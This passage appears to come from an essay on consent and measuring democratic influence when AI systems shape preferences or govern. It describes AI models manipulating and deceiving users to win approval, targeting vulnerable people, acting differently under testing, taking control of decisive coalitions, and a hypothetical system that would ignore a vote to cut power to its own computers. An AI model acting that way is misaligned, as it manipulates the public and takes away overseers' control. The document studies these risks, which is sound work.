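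An *adaptive preference* is one that a person has adjusted to the options available. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, people do this unconsciously because it is uncomfortable to want something they can't have. If the authority closed the valley's school and let its only bridge decay, residents might stop wanting to stay years before anyone asked them to leave.

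But adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. A man who gives up hope of a singing career at forty and comes to love teaching has not necessarily deceived himself. For Article 3, who limited the options and why matters more than whether the new preference is rational. The authority that wants the valley could have neglected the bridge to change what the residents want.

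### Reasons, selected truths and manipulation

The authority can't avoid influencing the residents, since even telling them about the plan influences them. It persuades them by reasons if it gives them relevant considerations, such as records of two floods in thirty years, and lets them weigh these for themselves. It presents the truth selectively if it mentions both floods but not the flood wall built since. It manipulates a resident if it exploits a weakness in his judgment to get his agreement, for instance by waiting to ask a widower until the evening of his wedding anniversary, when he can hardly bear to be in the house.

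A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the resident knew exactly what the authority was doing and why. The flood records would probably still persuade him. The selective account would persuade him much less once he heard about the wall, and the widower might well tear up the form. But the test fails for tricks that work even on people who recognize them. Most shoppers understand why prices end in 99, and shops still use such prices.

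### The same facts in two orders

Suppose the authority's AI system has ten true facts about the move and will tell every resident all of them, but has to choose the order. It can predict that 70 percent will agree if it starts with the floods and ends with the loss of neighbors, and only 30 percent if it reverses the order.

If nobody reacts in the opposite way, 600 of the 2,000 residents would sign in either order, 600 would refuse in either order, and the other 800 would sign or refuse depending on which facts came first. Whoever chooses the order therefore decides the answer for those 800 people, without lying to them or hiding anything.

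The system could toss a coin for each resident. About 1,000 people would then agree, and nobody would have steered the total. But about 400 of them would have signed only because of how the coin landed. Alphabetical order would still put some facts first. Someone would also have to choose the facts, and a list with five about floods and one about neighbors favors moving in almost any order. The residents could ask their own questions instead, but they might not know what to ask.

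Research on human choice suggests that any way of presenting a choice affects the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences only when asked for them. In a classic experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although both rates described the same odds. Answers also depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

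A presentation can still be neutral in a weaker sense, if nobody chose it for its effect on the answer. A human official who lists the facts as they occur to her may meet this standard without trying. The standard is harder to meet for an AI system that can predict the effect of every order, because its operator could have picked even a harmless-looking ordering rule for its result. The authority could address this by letting someone with no stake in the reservoir choose the order, or by choosing it at random.

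Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when a different description would have led to a refusal. *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (Hanna, 2011) points out that a person may consent under one description of an act and refuse under another that is equally informative, which makes it unclear whether she has waived her right. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* (Gelinas, 2015) replies that being prone to such reversals does not by itself invalidate consent, and *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* likewise argues that they don't undermine it in general. This seems right for ordinary medicine, since doctors can describe almost any treatment by its benefits or its risks, and patients could validly consent to very little if framing effects invalidated consent. It seems less convincing for the valley's residents, because the energy authority wants a particular answer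 and could choose the description that produces it.

One could count people as consenting only if they agree under each of several fair presentations of the facts. The residents would hear the facts in both orders, some weeks apart, and only the 600 who agreed both times would count. The authority could then not win over the other 800 by choosing the order.

The proposal has several difficulties. A second answer is not independent of the first, because people remember what they said, and Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. Requiring a yes every time also favors refusal. Suppose a woman firmly wants to move but has a 5 percent chance of saying no each time she is asked, perhaps because she is tired or misreads the question. She would say yes to both of two presentations about 90 percent of the time, but to all of ten only about 60 percent.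 And the authority could choose five presentations that all favored the reservoir, so the plan's opponents would have to write some of them.

More fundamentally, presenting a request in several ways can show that its wording shaped the answer, but not what the evening assistant did to the residents over the previous two years. The fox would call the grapes sour in whatever order he heard the facts. Requiring several presentations would still be worthwhile for irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley, if people whose answers changed could get independent advice and more time.

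### Experiments with AI persuaders

The strongest evidence that AI systems could shape consent comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat about a neutral topic.

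| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while experienced fundraising canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

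AI seems to be better at changing opinions mostly because it can write more. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false. An AI system that sent the valley's residents forty claims might therefore win more signatures than one that sent ten, even if some were wrong.

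When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the humans' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had vanished. This is only partly reassuring for consent, because a signature remains valid after the signer's opinion changes, and the valley could be flooded before a resident has second thoughts.

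A waiting period between the discussion and the signature would help if opinions returned to what they had been. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, recommends such a period before votes on citizens' proposals. He gives the example of Qatar, where 90.6 percent of voters in November 2024 approved ending elections to the legislative council, only a few weeks after the emir announced the referendum. But the follow-up survey didn't measure opinions after days or weeks, so it can't be used to decide how long the wait should be. An AI system could also keep talking to people while they waited, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

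### What happens in ordinary conversations

The AI systems in those experiments had instructions to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the user usually wanted help or advice. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, and the research team included Anthropic researchers. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that are not authentically hers or acts against her own values. In one example, which resembles the valley, someone who cares about a forest might talk to an AI system about a development project and, under unnoticed pressure, come to believe that economic needs should override the forest's protection.

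To protect privacy, an AI model classified the conversations. In a validation test, over 95 percent of its ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. A severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs, such as users acting on a false belief, in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of regretted actions, such as users regretting a message Claude had written for them, in 0.018 percent.

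The study found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment, the kind of harm closest to what the evening assistant did. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could detect a case only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values had shifted without their noticing would have no reason to complain. In most of the concerning conversations, users had asked Claude for verdicts or instructions, so the study mainly shows how readily some people hand over their judgment.

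Neither study shows what AI would do to a whole electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had no rival AI system arguing the other side. A shift of 12.9 points on an opinion scale also does not mean that 12.9 percent of voters would switch parties. Opposing campaigns might cancel out much of each other's effect, and many voters would never spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations with one company's product and did not measure votes. The low rates they found also come from an assistant that nobody was using to win an election. Neither study covers a situation the charter's polity could face, in which one AI system talks to every adult for years on behalf of someone who wants a particular result.

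### Systems that can change the people who judge them

An AI system might shape people's preferences even if nobody wanted it to. Developers commonly train AI systems to maximize a *reward*, a score that represents what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the system can change what people want. In the paper's mathematical model, each action can affect both the world and the person's state of mind, including the preferences he uses to score the next action.

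In one of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, however, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposing him n times in a row earns

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

From the third exposure on, the system does better by changing Bob's wishes than by respecting his original ones. Maximizing his approval at the time he gives it is enough to cause this, without any hostile aim. If the energy authority rewarded an AI system for residents' approval, the system might similarly learn to make them want the reservoir.

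The obvious remedy, scoring everything by the preferences Bob had at the start, can keep people from changing and make them miserable. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later wanted to stop. Derek, another example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that scored by his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep encouraging him long after he wanted to give up. Scoring by final preferences would be worse, since the system could then change someone in any way that left them satisfied.

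Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards, and every one either allowed influence that people might object to or was too cautious to be practical. The most careful standard permits an action only if the person, in every state of mind he could reach, would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. No action meets that test in Bob's case, so the system could only do nothing. Several standards also depend on knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, which would be very hard to establish in a society where AI systems had taught, informed and entertained everyone since childhood.

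The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a teacher who gives a reluctant pupil a love of reading. Judging whether the influence was wrong therefore requires knowing how the preferences changed, not just that they did. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral judgments shift over time, designers should take account of changes that reflect learning but might ignore those that are only noise. Designers also cannot avoid the problem by fixing preferences permanently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to old preferences becomes less and less suited to a changing society.

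In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. If the same happened in the valley, 40 of the 2,000 residents would be at risk, and an inspector who read 30 conversations at random would have a little over a 50 percent chance of seeing none of theirs.

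The evidence from real users is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, so training on such ratings could encourage disempowering answers. But when they used one of Anthropic's scoring models to choose among Claude's answers to 360 difficult prompts, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

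### If every preference has been shaped

Someone could object that the fourth condition of consent is impossible to meet. Parents, schools, friends and advertisers shape what people want, and nobody has original preferences underneath. Kanwal and Tran add that societies often shape preferences on purpose, for example when schools teach tolerance or health services discourage smoking. If people couldn't consent once their judgment had been shaped, nobody would ever have consented to anything. An AI adviser might even leave the valley's residents better informed than their neighbors and newspapers would.

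The best reply is that the condition only requires that the party asking for consent has not itself produced the judgment it relies on. Consent protects people because they can refuse, and are more likely to refuse a bad plan than a good one. Suppose the authority's AI system could get 90 percent of the residents to agree either to warm flats near a hospital or to damp flats far from one. Their consent would then do nothing to protect them from the worse plan. When many independent people and institutions have shaped the residents' views, the authority can't count on agreement, so it has a reason to improve its offer.

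Kanwal and Tran propose that designers regulate how AI systems shape preferences, so that people can endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. This is a reasonable aim, but reflection is a weak safeguard if the same system also guides it. Residents would be better protected if they could hear from advisers whom the authority neither paid nor controlled, including some who opposed the reservoir.

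The reply leaves the difficult question of how much influence is too much, which no one can answer exactly. Democratic governments run schools that teach future voters, and few people think this makes their votes worthless. Pupils also learn from parents, rival parties and teachers who disagree with the government, but an AI system that taught, informed and advised nearly everyone would remove much of this variety. Article 1 has the same weakness as the reply, since ballots could fully determine an outcome even if an AI system had largely determined how people voted.

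## Measuring whether votes make a difference

People could form their opinions freely and still vote under a government that ignores the result. To find out whether Article 1 is hollow in this way, researchers can ask what the polity would have done if people had voted differently. This is a better test than the more obvious one of comparing election results with what the polity then does.

### Power and luck

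In 1980, the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. According to *Power and luck* (2012), he took power to be a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person wants. A farmer who wants rain and gets it is lucky, because it would have rained anyway. Another theorist, Keith Dowding, calls it "systematic luck" when a group regularly gets what it wants because of the kind of society it lives in, without exercising power.

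The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar distinction for political decisions. *Correspondence* is how often outcomes match what people voted for, whatever the reason. *Counterfactual influence* is how much the outcome would change if the votes were different and nobody directly changed anything else. For a choice between two options, A and B,

influence = P(A enacted | votes set to A) − P(A enacted | votes set to B)

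The first term is the probability that the polity gets A if the majority votes for A, and the second is the probability that it gets A if the majority votes for B. Influence is 1 if the vote always decides the outcome, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if the ruler always does the opposite of what the majority votes for.

Suppose voters choose A in 90 percent of elections. The table compares three rulers.

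| Ruler | Correspondence | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Always enacts A | 0.90 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Obeys every vote for A and half the votes for B | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Obeys any vote 80 percent of the time | 0.80 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Voters have the most influence under the third ruler, even though they get their way least often. If they began choosing B in 90 percent of elections, correspondence would fall to 0.10 under the first ruler and 0.55 under the second, but stay at 0.80 under the third. Voters who happen to agree with their ruler can therefore get their way more often than voters who have more influence, as long as the agreement lasts. A voter who cared only about this year's results might sensibly prefer the first ruler, but she would have no protection if they later disagreed.

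Kolodny has another reason to care about influence, which Bistagnino (2025) explains in *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*. Kolodny justifies democracy by a principle of equal influence, and argues that citizens of a representative democracy can avoid being the inferiors of those who govern if they keep enough control over decisions. The first ruler's subjects lack that control even when they are happy with everything he does. Bistagnino doubts that Kolodny's account captures how citizens and representatives interact. The formula above has the same limitation, because it covers elections but not the letters, meetings and protests between them.

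The influence test gives the wrong answer in some cases, but it handles the charter's original problem well. In that problem, the polity produces its energy the same way whoever wins, so the voters have zero influence over energy, even if most of them happen to like the policy.

A record of past elections may not reveal this. Only the votes for B distinguish the first ruler from the second, and ten elections might produce just one such vote. The second ruler has an even chance of ignoring that vote, in which case the two records will be identical.

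More elections would help, but votes and outcomes can match even when the votes have no influence, which is why the words "set to" are in the formula. Suppose people vote for heating subsidies before cold winters and for parks before mild ones. The ruler never looks at the ballots, but he reads the same weather forecasts as the voters and makes the same choices. After fifty elections the votes and the outcomes match perfectly, yet if someone had switched the ballots to favor parks before a cold winter, he would still have paid for heating. To measure influence, a researcher has to find or create a change in the votes that wasn't caused by something that also affects the ruler, such as the forecast.

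### What one vote can do

The same subtraction works for a single voter, if only her own ballot changes. She makes a difference only if everyone else's votes are tied. Suppose there are n other voters, an even number, and each is as likely to vote for A as for B, like someone tossing a coin. With two others, two of the four possible results are ties, so her chance of deciding is 1/2. With four others it is 6/16. In general,

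P(tie) = n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!) ÷ 2ⁿ

The part before the division sign counts the ways to split the others into equal halves, and 2ⁿ counts all the ways they could vote. For large n, Stirling's formula gives n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. Applying it to each factorial turns the first part into 2ⁿ × √(2πn)/(πn), so

P(tie) ≈ √(2/πn)

If a million other voters each choose independently and at random between two equally likely options, the chance that one more vote decides the result is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. This measure of voting power is named after Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946, and John Banzhaf, who arrived at it independently in the 1960s.

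Voting rules also affect a voter's chance of deciding the outcome. *How much does a vote count?* (Gelman and Katz, 2001) proves that if every combination of votes is equally likely, the average chance is highest under simple majority rule. A coalition that votes as a bloc raises its own members' chances but lowers the average. For example, each of nine voters has a 27 percent chance of deciding the outcome. If three of them agree to vote together for whatever most of the three prefer, their chances rise to 39 percent, but the other six voters' chances fall to 16 percent and the average falls to 23 percent.

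The main objection is that voters don't toss coins. If each of a million people votes for A with a probability of 51 percent instead of 50, the chance of a tie drops from 0.0008 to about 10⁻⁹⁰, which is effectively zero. That figure is also unrealistic, because nobody knows the probability so exactly in advance. If A's expected share could equally well be anything from 45 to 55 percent, the chance of a tie is about one in 100,000. Under this assumption, the chance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, rather than 1/√n as with coin tosses. Data from American and European elections fit 1/n better.

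A vote with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding an election may still be worth casting. If the better option is worth 100 to each of a million people, the vote's expected value to the polity is 1,000. But these figures depend mostly on how many people vote and how close the election is, so they are little help in judging whether Article 1 is hollow. A single voter's influence is her chance of breaking a tie multiplied by the majority's influence, and only the majority's influence reflects whether the ruler would obey.

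### How much the votes reach

An assembly might obey the voters perfectly on everything it decides and still decide very little. *Reach* is the share of all that is at stake in public decisions that is settled by decisions which respond to the vote:

reach = stakes of the decisions that respond to the vote ÷ stakes of all public decisions

Suppose the charter's polity makes 100 public decisions in a year. The assembly makes 95 of them, on matters such as park hours and school holidays, and always follows the voters. An AI system makes the other five, on energy, policing, wealth, defense and computing power, regardless of the election result. If those five decisions account for 97 percent of the stakes, an official could truthfully report that voters control 95 percent of decisions, even though their reach is only 3 percent.

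Moving decisions elsewhere or keeping them off the agenda can reduce the reach of votes without visibly reducing their influence in the assembly. If power over energy moves to an outside authority, for example, votes on the remaining questions may count as much as before. The total against which reach is measured has to include choices that nobody puts on the agenda, since leaving an old policy in place also affects people.

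Decisions can also respond only weakly to the vote. One could account for this by multiplying each decision's stakes by the voters' influence over it. If energy carried 40 percent of the stakes and voters had an influence of 0.1 over it, it would add 4 points, more than the 95 small decisions would add together even if voters had full control over them.

The weak point of reach is that it depends on estimates of the stakes. People will disagree about these for the same reasons they find it hard to agree on what is minor, so reach can only be a rough figure. But someone who thinks that parks and school holidays matter five times as much as in the example would still put the voters' reach at only about 13 percent, so the conclusion can hold despite a lot of disagreement about the numbers.

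### RAND's model of lost control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine which groups are able to decide, rather than how outcomes respond to votes. Their report for RAND, an American research institute, is titled *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* and uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

A *decisive coalition* is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a council of five people who decide by majority, any three form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

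They describe three ways in which AI could reduce people's control, and the council can illustrate each.

- **Human disenfranchisement.** Two members leave and nobody replaces them. Three people remain, and any two can decide.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems take the two empty seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one consists entirely of people.
- **AI agenda control.** All five people stay, but an AI system chooses which two of twenty plans they see. Any three of them can choose between those two plans, and no group of people can get any of the other eighteen.

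The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If it consisted of AI systems, people could no longer decide anything against those systems' wishes. A single minimal coalition isn't always a threat, because a council that required unanimity would also have only one, made up of all its members. Who belongs to the coalition therefore matters as well as how many coalitions there are.

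In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to choose to return power, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the systems' authority is. He and his colleagues are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

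These metrics can reveal a danger that measuring influence does not. Suppose AI systems hold three of the five council seats and vote as the public wants. The voters' influence is still 1, but it depends on the AI systems continuing to cooperate, because the two people on the council can't outvote them. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. Such a minimum would address this dependence before anyone lost influence.

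Finding out which coalitions are decisive is difficult. Researchers who relied on the charter's text would conclude that a majority of voters decides who sits in the assembly and a majority of the assembly decides energy policy, so Article 1 appears to be working. To discover that the assembly can't really reject an AI system's plan, they would have to know what would happen if it tried, which is the same kind of counterfactual that makes influence hard to measure. Override rates don't show what would happen, and neither did the record of 400 approved energy plans.

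### Gilens and Page, and their critics

Political scientists often try to measure influence by comparing policy with public opinion. For the best-known American study, Martin Gilens used survey questions on 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each proposal at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. In 2014, he and Benjamin Page concluded from these data that average citizens had "little or no independent influence", while economic elites and business groups had a great deal.

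Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stresses that Gilens and Page's claim is about causes. They did not argue that average Americans rarely got what they wanted. Average and wealthy Americans wanted much the same things, so policy could satisfy both even if it responded only to the wealthy. The dispute is about whether the United States has only this "democracy by coincidence", in which average citizens are, in Barry's terms, merely lucky.

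Researchers have disagreed about how often middle-income Americans get the policies they want just because the rich want them too. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes a finding from Branham, Soroka and Wlezien's *When do the Rich Win?* that the rich and the middle agree more than 90 percent of the time, and that the rich win only a little more often when they disagree. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that policy usually matches what the middle wants, which would explain why there has been no political backlash. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that policy did not match middle-income Americans' preferences often enough to leave them satisfied. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that representation by coincidence can be worrying but disagreed about how far it extends. This debate is about how often policy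 matches what the middle wants, and even a perfect match would not show that the middle had influence.

To separate the groups' influence, Gilens looked at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Policy on these proposals appeared to follow the affluent and ignore everyone else. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that selecting proposals this way produced a misleading result. Four invented proposals show the problem.

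| Favored more by | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Of the two proposals that the rich favored more, the one with 20 points more support from the poor has a 10-point higher chance of adoption. The same is true of the two that the poor favored more. But across all four, support among the poor seems to make no difference, because the average chance of adoption is 40 percent whether 30, 50 or 70 percent of them support a proposal. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

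The invented figures in the table fit two explanations equally well. The government may ignore the poor and adopt each proposal with a chance of 15 percent plus half the percentage of the rich who support it. Or it may give both groups equal weight, while something else, perhaps lobbying by billionaires, adds 10 percentage points to the chance of adopting any proposal the rich like more than the poor do.

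Enns found the same difficulty in the real data. He simulated 1,000 datasets in which both groups had equal influence and applied Gilens's method to them. The typical estimate was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to Gilens's 0.02 and 0.46. Correcting for the paradox made the estimates almost equal, but this doesn't prove that the groups have equal influence. When Enns simulated a government that followed only one group, both groups still appeared to matter under the corrected method, because the groups' preferences were too similar to separate.

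He did find that policy tracked overall public opinion, even after he controlled for the positions of business and other interest groups. This is better evidence against the claim that policymakers ignore ordinary people, but the association may arise because the public and the government react to the same events.

The data also can't show how much power the very rich have. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined earnings of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), an exchange between Enns and the statistician Andrew Gelman, Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top. Enns agrees, but points out that nobody can learn this from data on people at the 90th percentile.

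Gelman gives an example from his earlier work of how associations can mislead. He found that the political differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of richer voters better than those of poorer ones. Politicians' positions could track the views of the rich in their states without politicians giving the rich special attention. The fairest conclusion from the debate is that average Americans may well have substantial influence, but that Gilens's data can't be used to measure how much.

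### Electronic voting in Brazil

A shortage of voting machines in Brazil came much closer to an experiment, because it changed whose votes counted. Until 1994, voters had to write their candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. Many filled it in wrongly or left it blank, and 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. With 1,265 candidates running for the São Paulo state legislature in 1998, the authorities couldn't simply print all the names on the ballot. New electronic machines had a telephone-style keypad, displayed the chosen candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed an invalid number.

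Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied the effects of these machines. There weren't enough of them for the 1998 election, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. A town with 41,000 voters probably resembles one with 40,000 in most other ways, so a sudden difference at the cutoff is good evidence of the machines' effect. Fujiwara found that the machines didn't change turnout, but they reduced uncounted votes for the state legislature by an amount equal to more than 10 percent of turnout, and by more where illiteracy was higher.

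To see whether governments responded, Fujiwara compared states over time. Suppose 80 percent of voters in one state lived in municipalities above the cutoff, and 20 percent in another. The first state would have gotten most of its newly valid votes in 1998, and the second in 2002, when every municipality had machines. If these votes affected spending on health care, which mattered especially to poorer Brazilians, that spending should have grown faster in the first state after the 1998 election and in the second after 2002.

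Fujiwara found this pattern. Another cause could explain why states with large towns spent more on health only if it reversed direction in time with the elections. He estimates that giving an effective vote to about a tenth of the electorate raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, and health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Among uneducated mothers, the proportion with more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the proportion of low-weight births fell by half a point. He found no such effects among more educated mothers, so a general improvement in health is a less likely explanation.

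This design comes closer to the definition of influence because the votes changed while most other things stayed the same. Poor Brazilians presumably wanted better clinics before the machines arrived. The machines changed whether officials could count their ballots, and the rollout depended on how many machines the manufacturer could produce, not on health policy. Gilens had no comparable change to study, so he had to use statistics to separate the causes of the opinions and policies he observed.

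The Brazilian case is also an imperfect experiment. *Free or fair elections?* points out that the machines also made it harder for officials to falsify the count and more tempting for people to vote twice, so some of the change in the results may have come from less fraud instead of fewer mistakes. Politicians might also have governed differently simply because they could no longer rely on a false count. Fujiwara's figures show that a moderate change in the votes had a considerable effect on one area of policy, under human politicians who wanted to win the next election, but they don't convert into a number between −1 and 1.

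### How to test an AI government

Testers could copy an AI system, give every copy the same data and instructions, and change only the election result, which is impossible with a human government. Suppose the system makes energy policy under the charter. The testers run it 200 times after a vote for plan A, and it adopts A in 190 runs. After a vote for plan B, it adopts A in 150 of 200 runs. The vote's estimated influence is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The voters have some effect on energy policy, but the system usually makes the same choice whichever plan wins.

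*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) offers a theoretical basis for this kind of test by modeling a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision. Researchers can then apply the standard requirements of social choice theory to the system. One is that every option must win under some set of votes. A system that always chose A would fail this requirement, but it is weak enough that a system that chose B only if all million adults voted for it would pass. Researchers would learn much more by measuring influence at several majorities, such as 51, 60 and 80 percent.

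When the testers change the votes, they must also let everything that follows from the votes change. After a vote for plan B, different people would sit in the assembly and give the AI system different instructions. If the testers changed the election result but kept the old instructions, they would leave out the main way an election affects policy and underestimate its influence. They would need to simulate the new assembly, the officials, the power companies and any other AI systems involved. Errors in simulating the people could distort the test's findings, though volunteers could play some of the parts.

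An invented election result may also conflict with the rest of the system's data. If 80 percent of voters chose A, that data will be full of polls, speeches and letters favoring A, and a reported landslide for B will look like a mistake or a test. Changing the polls too would defeat the purpose, since a system that followed only polls would then appear to obey the vote. One solution is to use close elections. If A won by 351,000 votes to 349,000, moving 1,001 votes reverses the result and leaves the other evidence believable. The drawback is that a system might respond differently to narrow wins and landslides, for example by treating a narrow win as a tie but obeying a landslide.

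Simulations need checking against real decisions, because an AI system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Changing real ballots would be fraud, but the polity could copy the Brazilian rollout. If a new kind of ballot helped more people vote correctly, a lottery could decide which ten of twenty districts got it first. Researchers could then see whether spending moved toward what the newly counted voters wanted, first in those ten districts and later in the rest. This works only for services that can differ between districts, such as clinics and schools. For a war or a single national power grid, researchers would have to rely on simulations and on the few occasions when an election produced an unexpected winner.

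To estimate reach, the testers should choose what to examine from a list of all the polity's major decisions, whoever makes them. If they tested only the 95 decisions on the assembly's agenda, they would find perfect influence and miss 97 percent of the stakes. They should also measure what happens to the power supply or the distribution of wealth, not just whether the assembly passed an act, because an AI system could interpret the new act much like the old one.

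Independent testers would need a working copy of the system and the data it uses, which its owner might refuse to provide. The system's developers could run the tests, but their result would deserve less trust, particularly if they stood to gain from a high score. Any result would apply only to the version tested, because an update to the AI model could change how it responds to elections even if the charter, the assembly and the ballot stayed the same. The testers would then have to repeat the tests.

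## Cases where the influence test gives the wrong answer

The influence test can wrongly give a polity a score of 1 when its voters control very little, or 0 when nobody has taken anything from them. Six versions of the charter's polity show where the test fails and how to repair it.

### A system that would overrule some votes

Suppose people vote on three energy plans, A, B and C, and an AI system has carried out the winning plan after each of the last ten elections. Voters chose A six times and B four times. They have never chosen C, which would cut the power to the AI system's computers. If a majority ever chose C, the system would keep plan A running.

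The record shows perfect obedience, and testers who compared only A with B would find an influence of 1. To discover the problem, they have to set the votes to C:

P(C enacted | votes set to C) − P(C enacted | votes set to A) = 0 − 0 = 0

The voters can choose between A and B, but they cannot control whether the polity gets C. The fix is to test every option people might come to want, including those they have never chosen.

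C matters even though nobody seems to want it, because voters' control over energy depends partly on what would happen after votes they may never cast. Political theorists have had a similar debate about Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions for every set of rankings they might have. Critics replied that the troublesome rankings rarely occur in practice. Ingham (2018) argues in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* that this reply fails even if such rankings are rare.

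The AI system resembles Black, a character in an argument about free will in Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide and steps in only if Jones is going to choose differently, which he might know from a twitch that has always come before one of the two choices. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, even though Jones could not have done otherwise.

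The charter's voters do not govern themselves merely because their own choices explain every energy policy so far. Those choices may make them responsible for the policies without giving them control. *Responsibility and Control* (1982), a reply to Frankfurt, agrees with him that responsibility need not require control. The voters may deserve the blame for plan A's pollution because they freely chose A, but Article 1 was supposed to give them control as well.

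Some critics of Frankfurt object that Jones keeps a tiny alternative, because he could have given the sign that makes Black step in. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt answers that such a "flicker" is not a morally significant action. The voters have a larger alternative than Jones. They could cast 400,000 ballots for C, and everyone would see the AI system disregard them. If people still had a counterweight, they could treat the disregarded vote as the signal to strike.

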